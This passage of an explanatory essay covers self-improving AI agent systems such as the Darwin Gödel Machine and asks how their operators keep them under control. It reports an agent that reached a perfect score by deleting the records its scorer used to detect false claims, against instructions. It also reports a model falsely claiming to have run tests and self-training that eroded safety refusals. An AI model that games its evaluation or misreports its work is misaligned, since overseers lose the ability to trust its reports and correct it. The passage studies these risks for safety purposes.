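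The researchers did find cheating in a separate experiment. The language model sometimes claimed to have run a test when it hadn't, so the researchers scored agents on whether they prevented such false claims. One line of agents made real progress and reached 1.67 out of 2. Another reached 2 after only two changes, but the second change removed the records that the scoring program used to detect false claims, without fixing the problem. The agents had been instructed to leave those records alone. The scoring code was hidden from them at the time, and this sort of cheating was more common when they could see it.

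The agent didn't need a goal of its own or a wish to deceive to do this. The loop selects whatever scores well, and interfering with the measurement scored better than solving the problem. A Gödel machine could have a similar fault if its axioms equated success with a high reading on some instrument, but its designers could at least read those axioms. In a loop that selects by score, the real criterion includes every way of getting a high score that the designers overlooked. The loop's designers found this one by reading the code of an agent that had succeeded suspiciously quickly, which worked because the change was short and the history was complete.

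Zhang and colleagues suggest adding safety to the score so that the loop also selects for it. This would help with whatever the safety test measured, but agents that interfered with the test would gain the same advantage as the agent that deleted the records. Zhang and colleagues also mention that an unmodifiable part could evaluate the rest of the system and halt it. This is close to the fixed code that the logical obstacle seemed to require.

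### Systems that change how they change

The Darwin Gödel Machine depends on the assumption that an agent better at programming will also be better at improving itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two abilities often don't match. For example, an agent that solves 50% of the problems might produce no offspring that do better, while another that solves 40% has descendants that solve 60%. The paper's system therefore evaluates an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Wang and colleagues intend this to approximate the Gödel machine, which also evaluates a rewrite by everything that follows from it.

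Safety checks usually look at one version of a system at a time. But if an agent's present score poorly predicts how capable its descendants will be, its present behaviour may also poorly predict how safe they will be, though Wang and colleagues did not set out to measure that.

The survey also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while it works on a problem. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a new version is tested before it joins the archive. But when an agent changes in the middle of a job, people can test only the version that starts the job, unless they pause the agent.

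In other systems, the procedure for modification can also change. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) names two, Gödel Agent and the more recent Hyperagents, and credits them with gains in several fields. Approving the procedure once is therefore not enough for such systems. Operators can still control them from outside, through the computer they run on, the model they call and the tests the operators run.

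### Losing safety without losing skill

All these systems leave the language model unchanged and rewrite the code around it. When a model trains on its own output, the changes are harder to inspect. *Your Agent May Misevolve* reports that every model tested did worse on safety tests after such self-training than before. It also reports that each round of training removed a little more of what the developers had taught the model about safety.

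A model can lose its tendency to refuse dangerous requests while getting better at programming, and a loop that selects only for skill would not detect the loss. A safety test can detect it, but a badly designed one can miss a gradual decline. Suppose a model refuses 95% of dangerous requests and loses one percentage point each round. If the developers reject a new version only when it scores more than two points below the previous one, they will accept every version, and after 20 rounds the model will refuse only 75%. If they apply the same two-point limit to the original model's score, they will reject the third version.

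The study is evidence that self-training can make models less safe, but it doesn't show that this is inevitable. Developers can mix safety examples into the training, or go back to an earlier version when the model fails a test. Both remedies require them to keep control of the training and keep a copy of the original model that the system can't alter.

### How far systems rewrite themselves in 2026

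The published systems improve themselves within limits that people set. Zhang and colleagues chose the model, the test problems and the number of rounds. They left it to future work to let an agent rewrite the program that trains its model. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and was expensive. They also expected better models to make some of the surrounding code unnecessary. If so, a new model would soon have provided some of the agent's gains anyway.

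AI companies use their models to help develop the next ones. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models, supervised by people, "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. These are the company's own figures, and it used its own models to rate who had led the work, so they are weaker evidence than an outside count. Still, a small bias in the ratings could not explain such a large rise.

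Anthropic also found no sustained doubling in the pace of development, which is compatible with Claude leading 26% of the work. If research tasks are done one after another and Claude's 26% came to take no time at all, the other 74% would still take as long as before, so the whole would go about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI systems would have to do half of the work instantly, or speed up the rest as well. Waiting for experiments to finish or computers to become free can slow even a team that comes up with ideas quickly.

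Whether self-improvement accelerates depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. If successive rounds raise a system's performance by 10 points, then 5, then 2.5 and so on, the total gain never passes 20, even though the system keeps improving itself. If they add 10, 11, 12.1 and so on, progress accelerates. The Darwin Gödel Machine shows that improvements to the code around a model can help produce further improvements, but 80 rounds with a fixed model can't show which pattern would hold for AI research as a whole.

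The pace of rewriting matters for control because people need time to check each change. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced 80 rewrites in two weeks, fewer than six a day, so one person could have read them all. If a system produced hundreds an hour, its operators would have to read only a sample or have another program check them. A copy of the system could miss the same errors as the original, and operators couldn't rely on reports from any checking program that the system could edit.
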